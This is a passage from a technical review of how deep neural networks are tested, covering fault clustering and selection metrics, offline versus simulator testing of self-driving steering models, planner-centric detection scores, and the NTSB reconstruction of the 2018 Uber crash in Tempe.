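In small test sets, diversity should correlate about equally with the number of mispredictions and the number of clusters they hit, because the two counts are almost the same. The 12-layer network for small photographs mispredicted about 17% of its test images, so a random set of 100 contains about 17 mispredictions. If the 187 clusters are of similar size, these would hit about 16 different ones. With 60 sets, a correlation of 0.29 is significant and one of 0.20 is not, so the difference between "significant" and "not significant"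 could easily be chance. In sets of 1,000, about 171 mispredictions would hit roughly 112 clusters, so the two counts can differ more.

### The fault detection rate

In 2024, Aghababaeyan and colleagues turned the finding about diversity into a selection method, DeepGD. It uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and alters candidate test sets and keeps the best, to find sets that score high on both uncertainty and geometric diversity. To compare it with other methods, they used the fault detection rate:

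$$\mathrm{FDR}(S)=\frac{|F_S|}{\min(|S|,|F|)}.$$

Here |*F<sub>S</sub>*| is the number of clusters that the selected set *S* hits, |*S*| is the number of inputs in it and |*F*| is the total number of clusters. The denominator is the highest number of clusters that a set of that size could hit. A set of three inputs whose only mispredictions are two from the same cluster scores 1/3, or 33%. DeepGD scored higher than nine other methods and beat the second best by up to 4 percentage points. But it uses VGG-16 features to choose diverse images, and the clusters come mainly from the same features, so some of its lead may reflect this overlap.

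*CAFD*, from May 2026, describes a newer method and compares it with five others on three image networks. These are its results for CIFAR-10, on which the network had 319 clusters in total. The third column follows from the rate and the denominator:

| Images selected | CAFD's rate | Clusters hit | Second-best rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.75 | 75 | 0.68 |
| 300 | 0.57 | 171 | 0.56 |
| 500 | 0.73 | 233 | 0.71 |
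| 1,000 | 0.96 | 306 | 0.92 |

Between 100 and 300 images, the number of clusters more than doubles but the denominator triples, so the rate falls. Rates for different budgets are therefore not comparable. The paper reports a 22% improvement at 100 images, which is the share of the remaining gap to a perfect score that CAFD closed. The difference in score is 7 percentage points. CAFD's lead over the second-best method averages about 5 points across all three networks and six budgets.

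The number of mispredictions limits the fault detection rate. Each selected image can add at most one cluster, so a method that hits 75 clusters with 100 images must have found at least 75 mispredictions. When the budget is smaller than the number of clusters, the rate cannot exceed the share of selected inputs that are mispredictions. On the film reviews, DAT found 34.5 mispredictions in 125 inputs, so its rate would be low if there were many clusters.

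The way CAFD works also supports using the misprediction count. *CAFD* calls comparisons based on that count "highly misleading", but the method is a logistic regression trained to predict whether the network will mispredict an image. Some of its inputs, such as an image's distance from its nearest training examples, may spread the selection out as a side effect, but its training target does not reward finding new faults. On these networks, it still hit the most clusters, while RTS, which was designed to combine uncertainty with diversity, never ranked above third.

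According to *CAFD*, the same clustering method appears in TEASMA, a 2024 method for judging whether a test set is adequate, and in DATIS, one of the methods that CAFD outperformed. These studies are not independent evidence that clusters correspond to faults. Lionel Briand co-wrote the 2021 clustering study and the papers on DeepGD, TEASMA and CAFD, and Mahboubeh Dadkhah co-wrote the last three. A different group developed DATIS, but they adopted the clustering method without testing it. If the method wrongly splits or merges faults, all the results that depend on it may be wrong in the same way.

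The rankings also conflict across research groups. *CAFD* left out DSA and related methods because earlier studies found them to be of limited effectiveness, whereas Zhang and colleagues recommend DSA as the best method for finding faults in classifiers. They base that advice on averages over all 22 classification settings, where DSA led on both measures. A tester who followed the advice for a review classifier would get many mispredictions but, by Zhang and colleagues' own cluster counts, little variety among them.

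### Estimating accuracy in use

Testers who want to estimate how often a network will be wrong should still count mispredictions, as Cobb and Mills argued for failures in ordinary software. If they draw *n* inputs at random and the network mispredicts a share *p* of all inputs, the share in the sample has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For *p* = 10%, the standard error is 4.2 percentage points with 50 labels and 2.1 with 200, since halving it takes four times as many labels.

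Zhang and colleagues tested how well each selection method estimates accuracy by comparing accuracy on the selected set with accuracy on the whole test set. In the classification settings, random choice was off by an average of 1.97 percentage points and DSA by 73.07. DSA was so far off because it favoured mispredictions. They made up almost all of its selection from the film reviews, which gave an estimated accuracy of about 2% for a network that was right 87% of the time. On steering, neuron coverage was the best method for finding mispredictions and the worst for estimating performance.

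Methods that choose diverse inputs came close to random choice, with average errors of about 2.2 points. Four methods designed specifically to estimate performance did worse than random choice on the classification tasks. One of them, DeepEST, was off by 22.68 points because it selects for mispredictions.

That figure may make DeepEST look worse than it is. A sample with too many likely mispredictions can still give a good estimate if testers know each input's probability of selection. Suppose a program marks 1,000 of 10,000 inputs as suspicious, and testers label 100 random inputs from the suspicious group and 100 from the rest. They find 60 mispredictions in the first group and 3 in the second. The unweighted misprediction rate is 63 out of 200, or 31.5%. Weighting each group by its size gives 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 3% = 8.7%, an unbiased estimate for the whole collection. Zhang and colleagues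 define the estimate as the accuracy on the selected inputs and mention no weights. With weights, testers can estimate the misprediction rate and still have far more mispredictions to study than a random sample of the same size would give them. DSA can't be corrected this way because it always takes the highest-scoring inputs, so the others have no chance of selection.

Even a random sample can mislead if the inputs in use come from a different distribution. The same digit network correctly classified 98.7% of the original test images, 92.1% of a set in which half the images were corrupted, and 50.1% of a set in which half were adversarial.

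## Simulation and replay: which prediction errors lead to safety violations

A steering network helps determine its own inputs, unlike a network that reads digits. If it turns the car slightly too far left, the next frame shows the road from slightly further left. Stored test images can't reproduce this effect because the network wasn't steering when the camera recorded them. Researchers therefore distinguish offline from online testing. Offline (open-loop) testing runs the network alone on fixed, labelled data and measures prediction errors, from which testers count mispredictions. In online (closed-loop) testing, the network controls a real or simulated vehicle, so its outputs affect its later inputs, and testers can observe safety violations such as leaving the lane.

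### How small steering errors add up

*Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), by Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, describes how a simulator closes this loop. After each steering angle, a vehicle model calculates how the car moves, and the simulator draws the next image from the new position.

Suppose a car with 2.7 metres between its axles drives at 30 km/h, and its front wheels point slightly away from the correct angle. The heading drifts at a steady rate, so the sideways offset grows with the square of the time:

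$$y \approx \frac{(vt)^2\,\delta}{2L},$$

where *v* is the speed, *t* the time, *L* the distance between the axles and δ the steering error in radians. An error of 1 degree to the left moves the car 0.2 metres after one second, 0.9 after two and 2.0 after three. If the error instead switches between 1 degree left and 1 degree right on every frame, at 30 frames a second, the car moves only about 2 centimetres in three seconds. The average size of the error is 1 degree in both drives. Neither contains a single misprediction under the 10.3-degree tolerance that Attaoui and colleagues used for steering.

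The formula assumes that the error stays constant, which it rarely does. As the car drifts, the network receives images of the road taken from further to one side. It may steer back if its training images included such views; otherwise the views become less and less familiar and the errors may grow. Feedback can therefore make an error harmless or turn it into a lane departure, and the size of the error on a stored image isn't enough to predict which will happen.

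### The same scenarios, offline and online

Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021), in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, measured how often offline and online tests agree. They used Autumn, Chauffeur and Komanda, three public steering networks from a Udacity competition. For online testing, they connected each network to PreScan, a commercial driving simulator. They generated 90 scenarios that together covered every pair of values for 32 attributes, such as road type, weather and the car's speed.

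For the offline test of a scenario, the simulator supplied a sequence of *n* images and the correct steering angle $\theta_i$ for each. The network's angles $\hat\theta_i$ gave the mean absolute error,

$$\mathrm{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\theta_i-\hat\theta_i\right|.$$

For the online test, the network steered the car through the same scenario, and the researchers recorded the car's greatest distance from the centre of its lane. They counted an average error of 2.5 degrees or more as unacceptable offline, and a distance of about one metre or more as unacceptable online. The results for the 90 scenarios were:

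| Network | Small error, stayed in lane | Small error, violation | Large error, stayed in lane | Large error, violation | Tests disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 13 | 40 | 1 | 36 | 46% |
| Chauffeur | 18 | 57 | 0 | 15 | 63% |
| Komanda | 13 | 53 | 1 | 23 | 60% |

The offline test missed 150 of the 224 violations. In one of these scenarios, the error was below 1 degree on every image, yet the car ended up more than 1.5 metres from the centre of the lane. Large errors came with a violation in all but two cases. Both exceptions were close to both thresholds, and Ul Haq and colleagues found that the car had stayed within a metre of the centre only because the road was short.

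That second result partly reflects how often the networks broke the lane requirement, which they did in 83% of all runs. Even if the size of the error had made no difference, about 63 of the 76 runs with large errors would have ended in a violation, compared with the 74 that did. Large errors therefore carry some information, but violations were so common in the simulator that almost any warning would have been right most of the time.

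The researchers derived the 2.5-degree threshold from a car at 30 km/h that drifts one metre in 2.7 seconds. That figure is right for a car that travels in a straight line 2.5 degrees off course. But if the angle is that of the front wheels, as its range of ±25 degrees suggests, the car follows a curve, and by the formula above an error of only 0.6 degrees is enough for it to drift one metre in that time. A lower threshold would catch more of the missed violations. However, the three networks had average errors of between 0.9 and 1.4 degrees on Udacity's own test video, so all three would have failed at a threshold of 0.6 degrees. The average error also can't distinguish a steady bias from harmless jitter, whatever the threshold.

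Online tests can take up to half an hour per scenario, so the researchers also looked for conditions under which the offline result could replace the online one. One algorithm picked out the attributes that seemed to matter for each network, and another turned them into rules. The researchers then ran more scenarios for each rule until they knew its accuracy to within about 10 percentage points. In total they ran more than 700 scenarios, which took around 350 hours.

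The best rule, which applied to Chauffeur on straight roads with paved surroundings, predicted agreement between offline and online results with a probability of 71%. That is far above Chauffeur's overall agreement rate of 37%, but too low to justify skipping the online test. The rules also differed between networks. On curved roads, Autumn's offline and online results disagreed 95% of the time, whereas the rule for Chauffeur predicted agreement there, with 55% accuracy. The Autumn rule may be the most useful, since a tester can use it to identify where a good offline result is almost no evidence of a good online one.

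### A replication with the opposite result

Two years later, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2023), in *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems*, repeated the comparison and found that model-level and system-level tests mostly agreed. They objected to the earlier design because its correct angles came from the simulator's autopilot, which stayed in its lane and so received different images than a network drifting out of it would. They also objected that averaging over the whole scenario can hide a few seconds of large errors when the rest of the driving is good.

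They trained Autumn and Chauffeur to drive a small radio-controlled car around an 11-metre indoor track, both in reality and in a simulated copy. To make the networks fail, they corrupted the camera images with fog, blur, noise and similar effects. They then looked only at the three seconds before the car left the track. For each of those 63 frames, they found the most similar image in the training set and used its steering angle as the correct answer. Each network had 18 failing and 18 failure-free cases in each environment:

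| Environment and network | Failures missed offline | False alarms offline | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator, Autumn | 2 | 0 | 94% |
| Simulator, Chauffeur | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Small car, Autumn | 2 | 4 | 83% |
| Small car, Chauffeur | 0 | 5 | 86% |

With the errors averaged over whole scenarios instead, as Ul Haq and colleagues had done, the offline test missed more than half of the simulated failures. So the choice of window and labels explains much of the contradiction.

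This doesn't mean that an offline test can replace an online one. Stocco and colleagues had to let the car fail before they could identify the three seconds preceding the failure. Their images also came from drives by the networks they were testing, whereas the appeal of offline testing is that testers can reuse one recording for every network. They showed that a network makes large errors shortly before it leaves the road, but some of those errors may result from earlier, smaller ones. Small errors may have let the car drift to the edge of the track, where the correct response is a sharp turn back and a network that steers straight ahead is wrong by many degrees.

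The failures also differed in kind. Thick fog over the camera image can cause a large error immediately, while many of the PreScan scenarios used ordinary roads and weather. The failure-free cases came from a single lap for each network and environment, so 18 of them provide less evidence than 18 separate drives would.

The false alarms on the physical car show how a large error can be harmless, since errors are measured against one person's driving and there is often more than one good way to take a bend. In one of the Autumn cases, the human driver had come out of a bend too fast and was correcting the car's path on the straight. The network steered straight ahead, which was reasonable, but it counted as a large error because the label was the human's correction. In another case, the network began a left turn a few frames before the human did.

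### Can offline scores rank whole networks?

A tester who only wants to choose the better of two networks could tolerate wrong verdicts on single scenarios, as long as the network with the lower prediction error usually drives better. In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) tested whether it does, using CARLA, an open-source simulator with towns, traffic and pedestrians. They trained 45 networks that differed in training data, depth and training method, and evaluated each at several stages of training. Each evaluation consisted of 25 trips to a destination. The networks only steered, while an expert program with full knowledge of the town controlled the throttle and brakes.

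In a town and weather that the networks had not seen, the correlation between mean squared steering error and the share of completed trips was only 0.39, ignoring the sign. That accounts for about 15% of the variation. The training variants include some striking cases:

| Network variant | Mean squared error | Trips completed (of 25) |
|---|---|---|
| One camera, no disturbances in training | 0.0066 | 1 |
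| Unbalanced training data | 0.0065 | 9 |
| Training data balanced by steering angle | 0.0066 | 14 |

With only 25 trips each, the gap between 9 and 14 could be chance, but the gap between 1 and 14 is too large for that. The researchers also examined two networks with similar errors. One completed most of its trips, while the other crashed on every one. The second network usually drove well on straight roads and then turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction. The two networks could still have similar average errors because a single bad turn hardly changes an average over hours of driving.

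Better test images raised the correlation considerably, to 0.54 when the researchers added images from drives in which they had disturbed the steering, and to 0.77 when they used two extra cameras that faced 30 degrees left and right. Such images show the road from the position of a car that has strayed, a view that recordings of good driving lack. Replacing the mean squared error with another measure also raised the correlation. It was 0.61 for the absolute error, 0.65 when only the choice between left, straight and right counted, and 0.64 for the share of images on which the error exceeded a fixed fraction of the correct angle. The last two measures count mispredictions in the sense used here.

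Codevilla and colleagues found that adding up the signed errors over successive frames made no difference, although the drift formula suggests that this should matter most. They didn't explain the result. The sum may be uninformative for a network that detects and corrects its own drift.

All these correlations leave out the half of the networks with the worst offline scores. A narrower range of scores usually lowers a correlation, so the figures would probably be higher with every network included. Random variation in the 25 trips also lowers the figures. But a tester normally has to choose among the better networks.

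The networks of 2018 steered around simple towns, and later work has revised the findings for more capable networks. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) tested 82 variants of TransFuser, an end-to-end model, which goes directly from sensor data to a driving plan. TransFuser outputs waypoints, which are future positions for the car to follow. The tests used CARLA routes averaging 1.5 kilometres, with varied junctions and dense traffic. The main online measure was CARLA's driving score, the share of the route completed multiplied by a penalty factor for collisions and traffic offences. A car that completes 80% of its route with a penalty factor of 0.5 scores 40%.

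The measures that looked promising in 2018 did worse here. The number of wrong choices between left, straight and right had a correlation of only 0.22 with the driving score, and the count of errors above a relative threshold had one of 0.56. A common measure for current models, the distance between the last predicted waypoint and the expert's, did better than both. Aich and colleagues think the older measures succeeded in 2018 because the tests were so simple. The online measure may also explain part of the difference, since the 2018 study correlated errors with completed trips and ignored offences committed on the way.

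They proposed giving more weight to errors on images about which the model is uncertain. They measured uncertainty by running the model several times on the same image, each time with a random subset of its neurons switched off, and computing how much the outputs varied. The weighted error reached a correlation of 0.69, against 0.61 for the best earlier measure, and 0.80 when they measured uncertainty with several separately trained models. The new measure combines several error terms with optimised weights. If the researchers optimised those weights on the same 82 variants, the correlations are somewhat inflated. The variants were also similar to one another, since many were the same model at another stage of training or with some neurons switched off.

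On small physical vehicles, the new measure did best in short, staged scenarios with traffic lights and crossing toys. On a longer outdoor route, the plain error in steering and throttle correlated more strongly with the driving score than the new measure did. Even a correlation of 0.80 would leave more than a third of the variation unexplained.

A high offline score may not even show that a driving model uses visual input. Aich and colleagues cite a study in which a simple model without vision was competitive on an offline leaderboard. This is possible because most recorded driving is uneventful, so a car that continues as before will usually end up near where the human driver did.

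### Replaying recorded traffic

Replay offers a compromise between stored images and a full simulator. NAVSIM, a test framework from 2024, feeds real sensor recordings to a model, which outputs a plan. It then simulates the car following that plan for a few seconds on a map seen from above, and checks for collisions, progress and comfort. This makes up for a weakness of distance-based errors. A plan that ends three metres to the left of the human driver's has the same distance error whether it leads into an empty lane or into a lorry.

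The other road users keep to their recorded paths whatever the car does. If the car brakes earlier than the human did, the vehicle behind may drive straight through it, although a real driver would have slowed down. Because the model plans only once, from an image recorded on the human's path, replay of this kind also can't show how one error leads to the next. Aich and colleagues found that NAVSIM's score tracked driving performance less closely in CARLA, where traffic reacts, than in the setting it was designed for.

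### Errors that never reach the wheels

In many cars, the network only detects what is on the road, and a separate planner determines how the car responds. In these cars, most of the network's errors have no effect.

Suppose a car drives through a town at 30 km/h with 20 objects around it. In one frame the detector misses a parked car 20 metres behind. In another it misses a pedestrian who has stepped onto the road 15 metres ahead. Each frame has one missed object out of 20, so a plain error count is the same for both.

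Missing the parked car doesn't change what the planner does, but missing the pedestrian makes it continue at 30 km/h. If the detector finds the pedestrian after one second, which is 30 missed detections at 30 frames a second, and the car then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, it stops with 1.7 metres to spare. If the detector takes 1.5 seconds, or 45 missed detections, the car hits the pedestrian at about 21 km/h. The detector could miss the parked car any number of times and nothing would happen unless the car reversed.

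Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, turned this idea into a score. They trained a planner on 1.2 million recorded vehicle paths to predict where a car will be over the next four seconds, given the objects around it. The planner gives a probability for each square of a grid. They run it once with the true objects *o*\* and once with the detector's objects *A*(*s*), and measure how much the two predictions differ:

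$$\mathrm{PKL} = \sum_{\Delta} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(x_{t+\Delta}\mid o^*)\,\big\|\,p(x_{t+\Delta}\mid A(s))\big).$$

Here $x_{t+\Delta}$ is the car's position after a further time Δ. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and is zero if they are identical.

The two errors in the example show how it works. To keep the arithmetic short, let the planner choose only between braking and driving on:

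| Missed object | Missed objects in frame | Probability of braking, true objects | Probability of braking, detected objects | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parked car behind | 1 | 5% | 6% | 0.001 |
| Pedestrian ahead | 1 | 90% | 10% | 1.76 |

The second figure is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.9). The missed pedestrian's score is nearly 1,900 times the missed car's, and this difference arises without a hand-written rule that people ahead matter more than parked cars behind.

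Using real recordings from Boston and Singapore, Philion and colleagues deleted five vehicles at a time from the list of true objects. Their score rose when the missing vehicles were close or fast. The nuScenes Detection Score, a widely used measure that combines missed and false detections with errors in position, size, heading and speed, hardly changed. The worst error they found in a leading detector was reporting an object directly in front of the car when none was there. In the detector's best scene, it reported several people who did not exist, but the car was waiting at a traffic light and would not have moved anyway.

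They then made pairs of faulty detections that the two scores ranked in opposite order of danger, and asked people online which detection in each pair was more dangerous. Across 730 answers on 75 scenes, people agreed with PKL 79% of the time. This is evidence of what people find dangerous, but not of what leads to crashes, and some comments suggest that not everyone understood the task.

PKL also measures how much an error changes the plan, not how much harm it does. Suppose the detector reports a phantom pedestrian on an empty road, raising the probability of braking from 10% to 90%. The divergence is 1.76, the same as when the car fails to brake for a real pedestrian. To rank errors by risk, a tester would still need to multiply each error's frequency by its probability of harm.

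The score also depends on the planner. A cautious planner may brake for objects that a less cautious one ignores, so a missed detection that is serious in one car can be irrelevant in another. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023), which proposes another measure of this kind, points out that testers should check the planner first and compare only scores from the same planner.

### Do ordinary detection scores predict driving?

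If most detection errors are irrelevant, one would expect plain detection scores to say little about driving. The only direct test among these studies found the opposite. Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, put 16 detectors into the same simulated car, with the same tracker and planner, and let each drive the 36 CARLA routes that Aich and colleagues later used. The detectors worked from LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. The correlations, without their signs, were:

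| Offline measure | With driving score | With number of collisions |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes Detection Score | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Average precision | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Average shift in the planned path | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Average precision, weighted by heading accuracy | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Shift in the path's end point | 0.70 | 0.65 |

Average precision summarises missed and false detections over a range of confidence levels and weights every object equally. It still correlated with collisions more strongly than either measure based on the planner. Giving nearby objects more weight raised its correlation with collisions to 0.96 but lowered its correlation with the driving score.

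With only 16 detectors, the true correlation behind the measured 0.81 could plausibly lie anywhere between about 0.5 and 0.9, so the order of the measures is uncertain. The 16 detectors were eight designs, each tested halfway through training and at the end, which makes large differences in quality more likely and a high correlation easier to get. Schreier and colleagues also computed the offline scores from the detectors' own drives, so the images included situations that each detector had led the car into, which a fixed set of recorded images would not include. They measured shifts in the planned path in metres rather than PKL, so the result does not directly test Philion's score.

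The high correlations are compatible with most errors being harmless. A detector that is better overall misses fewer parked cars and fewer pedestrians, so it makes fewer errors in total and fewer dangerous ones. The total is therefore a fair guide to which detector leads to better driving, although it doesn't show which errors caused the collisions. It would be a poor guide if one detector had been tuned to remove mainly harmless errors, like the network retrained on vans and lorries in the earlier example.

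The rest of the system filters errors too. In this car, the tracker passed an object to the planner only after following it for four consecutive frames. A phantom object that lasted three frames therefore added three errors to the count but never reached the planner. The rule also delays the car's reaction to a real pedestrian by a few frames, even when the detector makes no mistake.

A driving researcher choosing between detectors has a strong practical reason to use offline scores. They took about four minutes to compute, while the simulated drives for one detector took three days.

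### Likely confusions and dangerous ones

For classifiers, the corresponding question is which wrong labels matter. Agarwal, Dorociak and Rettberg, in *Deep Learning Classifiers for Automated Driving*, look for the "critical" misclassifications of a network that recognises 43 kinds of German traffic sign. The word can mislead, because they use it for the confusions the network is most likely to make, which are not necessarily the most dangerous.

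With 43 signs, there are 43 × 42 = 1,806 possible confusions. For each pair, the researchers compared the network's outputs on training images of the two signs, and rated the quarter of pairs with the most similar outputs as "high" vulnerability. The network then mislabelled 388 of 10,000 test images, with 284 of the errors in the high group, 103 in the middle half and one in the lowest quarter. The method predicts fairly well where errors will occur, and it needs no test images.

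The classifier's outputs don't show how a car would respond to a sign. The network most often mistook one triangular danger sign for another, and a car might slow down for either. If the network mistook a danger sign for one that ends a speed limit, the car might speed up, but those signs look different and the network confused them less often. Agarwal and colleagues propose putting the most effort into the likely confusions, which is sensible for reducing the misprediction count but may do little for safety. Finding the dangerous confusions also requires knowledge of the planner and the road.

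### From the simulator to a physical car

Even an online test's reliability depends on how accurate its simulator is. In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) compared a small physical car with a careful digital copy of it. They matched the camera, track and speed, and trained three steering networks separately for each environment. The networks drove 642 single laps in total, under 19 kinds of image corruption and several adversarial attacks.

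On clean images, the steering angles had statistically indistinguishable distributions in the simulator and on the physical car, but the cars' positions on the track differed. The physical car took sharper, less regular lines, perhaps because real images are noisier and real motors respond with a delay. A tester who compared only the networks' outputs would have concluded that the simulator was a perfect substitute for the physical car.

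The failures differed more between simulated and physical laps. With corrupted images, the cars left the track for good in 152 of 285 simulated laps and in 191 of 285 physical ones. When the researchers attacked Chauffeur by adding a fixed, specially computed disturbance to every frame, it failed in 8 of 12 simulated laps but in none of the 12 physical ones. They suggest that the natural variation in real images weakens the attack. A tester who relied on the simulator would have underestimated the danger from corrupted images and overestimated the danger from attacks.

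The look of PreScan's images caused a similar problem. When Ul Haq and colleagues matched simulated sequences with real Udacity video, Chauffeur's average error differed by more than 2.5 degrees in about a third of the pairs, and it was always larger in the simulator. Some of Chauffeur's 72 simulated lane departures may therefore be due to the graphics. The share of runs with a violation also does not measure how often the networks would leave their lane in real use, because the researchers chose the scenarios to cover combinations of attributes, not to match the traffic and weather drivers meet.

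### Unstable results

In a later summary, Stocco and colleagues put the transferability between the simulated and the physical laps at 60%. Some of the other 40% may be due to chance, because each combination of network, disturbance and environment had only one lap. Suppose a car leaves the track in half of all laps under a certain amount of blur. Two laps in the same environment will then have different outcomes half the time. In general, if the probability of failure is *q*, two runs have different outcomes with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*), which is still 32% when *q* is 0.2. To separate the effect of the simulator from chance, the researchers would have had to repeat laps within each environment and see how often the outcomes matched.

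Simulator runs can differ even when the tester changes nothing, for instance because traffic moves at random or the computer delivers an image slightly late. Stocco and colleagues cite work on driver-assistance tests that lists simulator crashes, poorly controlled runs and wrong verdicts among the drawbacks of virtual testing. A single run near the limit of safe driving is therefore weak evidence, whether or not the car crashes, and a report of a violation should state how many of the repeated runs produced it.

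Rankings of test methods can be just as fragile. One study found that reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, was better than random choice at generating tests for a simulated driving system. *Reinforcement learning for online testing of autonomous driving systems* (2024) replicated that study and found that reinforcement learning was no better than random choice.

### Many crashes with one cause

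Simulated crashes measure safety more directly than mispredictions do, but they can overcount faults in the same way. In the study by Codevilla and colleagues, one network crashed on every trip, usually because it mistimed a turn or chose the wrong direction. Twenty-five such crashes may come from one or two faults. *Mind the Gap!* tested 19 kinds of image corruption at five strengths each, and one of its networks, DAVE-2, failed in 57 of the 95 simulated laps. A car that leaves the track in light, medium and heavy fog counts as three failures but probably reveals only one weakness.

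Testers could group crashes by similarity, as they group mispredicted images, but they would first have to decide what to compare. The location and the object hit are unreliable signs of the cause, because crashes at the same junction can have different causes and one cause can lead to collisions with different objects on different streets. The image at the moment of impact is also unreliable, since the decisive errors may have come seconds earlier. Another approach is to repair one suspected cause and repeat all the runs, but testers would need a control run without the repair, as in the retraining experiments on single clusters.

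Crashes can also hide faults, because a car that has crashed doesn't drive the rest of its route. Mispredictions on stored images can't hide faults this way, because the network is tested on every image whatever it does with the earlier ones. Suppose a route has nine bends followed by a junction. One fault gives the car a 30% chance of crashing at each bend it reaches, and another makes it crash at the junction every time. Out of 100 runs, about 96 end at a bend and 4 at the junction. If engineers remove the first fault, all 100 runs end at the junction, so the number of crashes stays at 100 even though the network has half as many faults.

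## Safety analyses, crash investigations and recalls

A crash in a simulator shows how one car responds to a network's errors, but a sensor maker may have to judge those errors before it knows which cars will use its product. IEE, the supplier that worked with the researchers behind HUDD and SAFE, is adding DNN-based products to its range of in-car monitoring systems. Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2022) note in *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs based on Feature Extraction* that safety standards require engineers to identify the situations in which such a system might be unsafe and to design countermeasures.

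Engineers who use HUDD or SAFE look at a few mispredicted images from each cluster and name what the images share. Then they judge how often that condition will occur in use, how it affects safety and what they can do about it. If a seat-occupancy network misclassifies child seats with bags in them, Attaoui and colleagues suggest retraining it on more pictures of objects in child seats and, if that doesn't work, adding another sensor such as radar. They expect such objects to cause only false alarms but consider misread gaze dangerous, so gaze errors could pose most of the risk even if bags cause most of the mispredictions.

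Attaoui and colleagues offer these judgements as illustrations, not measurements. Such judgements depend on details that a cluster doesn't show. In a system that warns parents who leave a child in a parked car, mistaking a bag for a child causes a false alarm, but mistaking a child for a bag means that no warning sounds. The effects of gaze errors vary too, and confusing "top left" with "top centre" probably changes nothing if the system treats both as looking away from the road. A false alarm is harmless only when the system responds with something like a beep, and is itself dangerous if the system brakes hard on a motorway.

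The procedure also relies on people correctly naming the condition from a few images. In the user study of SAFE by Attaoui and colleagues, five random images per cluster were enough. For the gaze network, which has about 25 clusters, an engineer would look at about 125 images instead of 5,000 or more. The study used a questionnaire, and *Supporting Safety Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Automated Debugging and Repair* (Fahmy, 2023) reports its results for five, ten and fifteen images. The researchers had a descriptive sentence for each unsafe condition, so a correct answer shows that the participant recognised the condition they had in mind. It doesn't show whether the participant could judge how dangerous that condition is.

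### Putting numbers on a condition

An engineer writing a safety requirement needs to know at what angle a head is turned too far, not just that a cluster of images shows heads turned too far. Fahmy's thesis, written with IEE as industrial partner, presents a tool for this, SEDE (Simulator-based Explanation for DNN failurEs), which describes a cluster of real images by ranges of a simulator's settings, such as the angle of the head or the direction of the light.

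SEDE starts from a cluster of real mispredicted images. A genetic algorithm varies a simulator's settings until the simulated images resemble those in the cluster, and it collects both images that the network gets wrong and ones it gets right. A rule-learning algorithm then derives a logical expression that separates the two groups by their settings, such as "head turned more than 40 degrees to the left and light from the right" (the numbers are invented). Engineers can use the expression to generate more such images and retrain the network on them.

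Fahmy evaluated SEDE on 26 clusters, 17 from head-pose detection and nine from locating facial features. He compared the network's accuracy under each condition SEDE described with its accuracy over all the simulator's inputs. This comparison shows whether the condition makes errors more likely or merely describes what they have in common. A cluster containing only mispredictions can't be used to tell the difference.

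The expressions can contain only what the simulator can vary, so the method cannot produce a rule about sunglasses if the simulator has none. Fahmy calls the conditions "hazard-triggering events", but the tool checks only whether the network is wrong. Whether an error leads to a hazard also depends on the rest of the car.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was driving itself at about 70 km/h while an operator sat behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, obtained the car's data and reconstructed what the software had made of the woman in the last seconds:

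| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (by radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (by lidar, from here on) | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Not moving after each change, otherwise along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
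| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software detected the woman early and tracked her until the crash, but it never classified her as a pedestrian. The changes of class harmed its predictions as much as the wrong classes did. To predict where an object would go, the software combined a typical goal for that class of object with the object's earlier positions, but it discarded those positions whenever the class changed. It gave objects in the class "other" no goal and treated them as stationary. Each change therefore removed the evidence that she was crossing the road, and when a class lasted long enough for the software to predict movement, it assumed that she was travelling along the lane like a vehicle or a cyclist.

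At 1.5 seconds, the software treated her as a stationary object and planned to steer around her on the right, the side she was walking towards. By 1.2 seconds, that plan no longer worked.

Uber's software could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared and could increase the braking by no more than 5 metres per second squared each second, so full braking took 1.4 seconds to build up. From 72 km/h, the car would have needed about 42 metres to stop. It was nearly 50 metres away when the label first changed to "bicycle", so it could still have stopped in time if the software had predicted the path correctly at that moment. By 1.2 seconds before impact, it was about 22 metres away and needed about 40 to stop.

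### From wrong labels to a collision

Other design decisions determined how the car responded. When a situation called for braking beyond the software's limits, the software delayed its planned braking for one second while it checked the danger or the operator took over, and it didn't warn the operator at the start of that second. If it still couldn't avoid the collision within its limits afterwards, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard only to reduce the force of an impact. The car was travelling at 63 km/h when it hit her.

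Braking immediately at 1.2 seconds before impact would have lowered the impact speed to only about 56 km/h under the original braking limits. After the crash, Uber quadrupled the rate at which braking could build up, which would have lowered the impact speed to about 37 km/h with the same maximum braking. These estimates ignore brake delay and the possibility that the pedestrian would have walked clear of a slower car.

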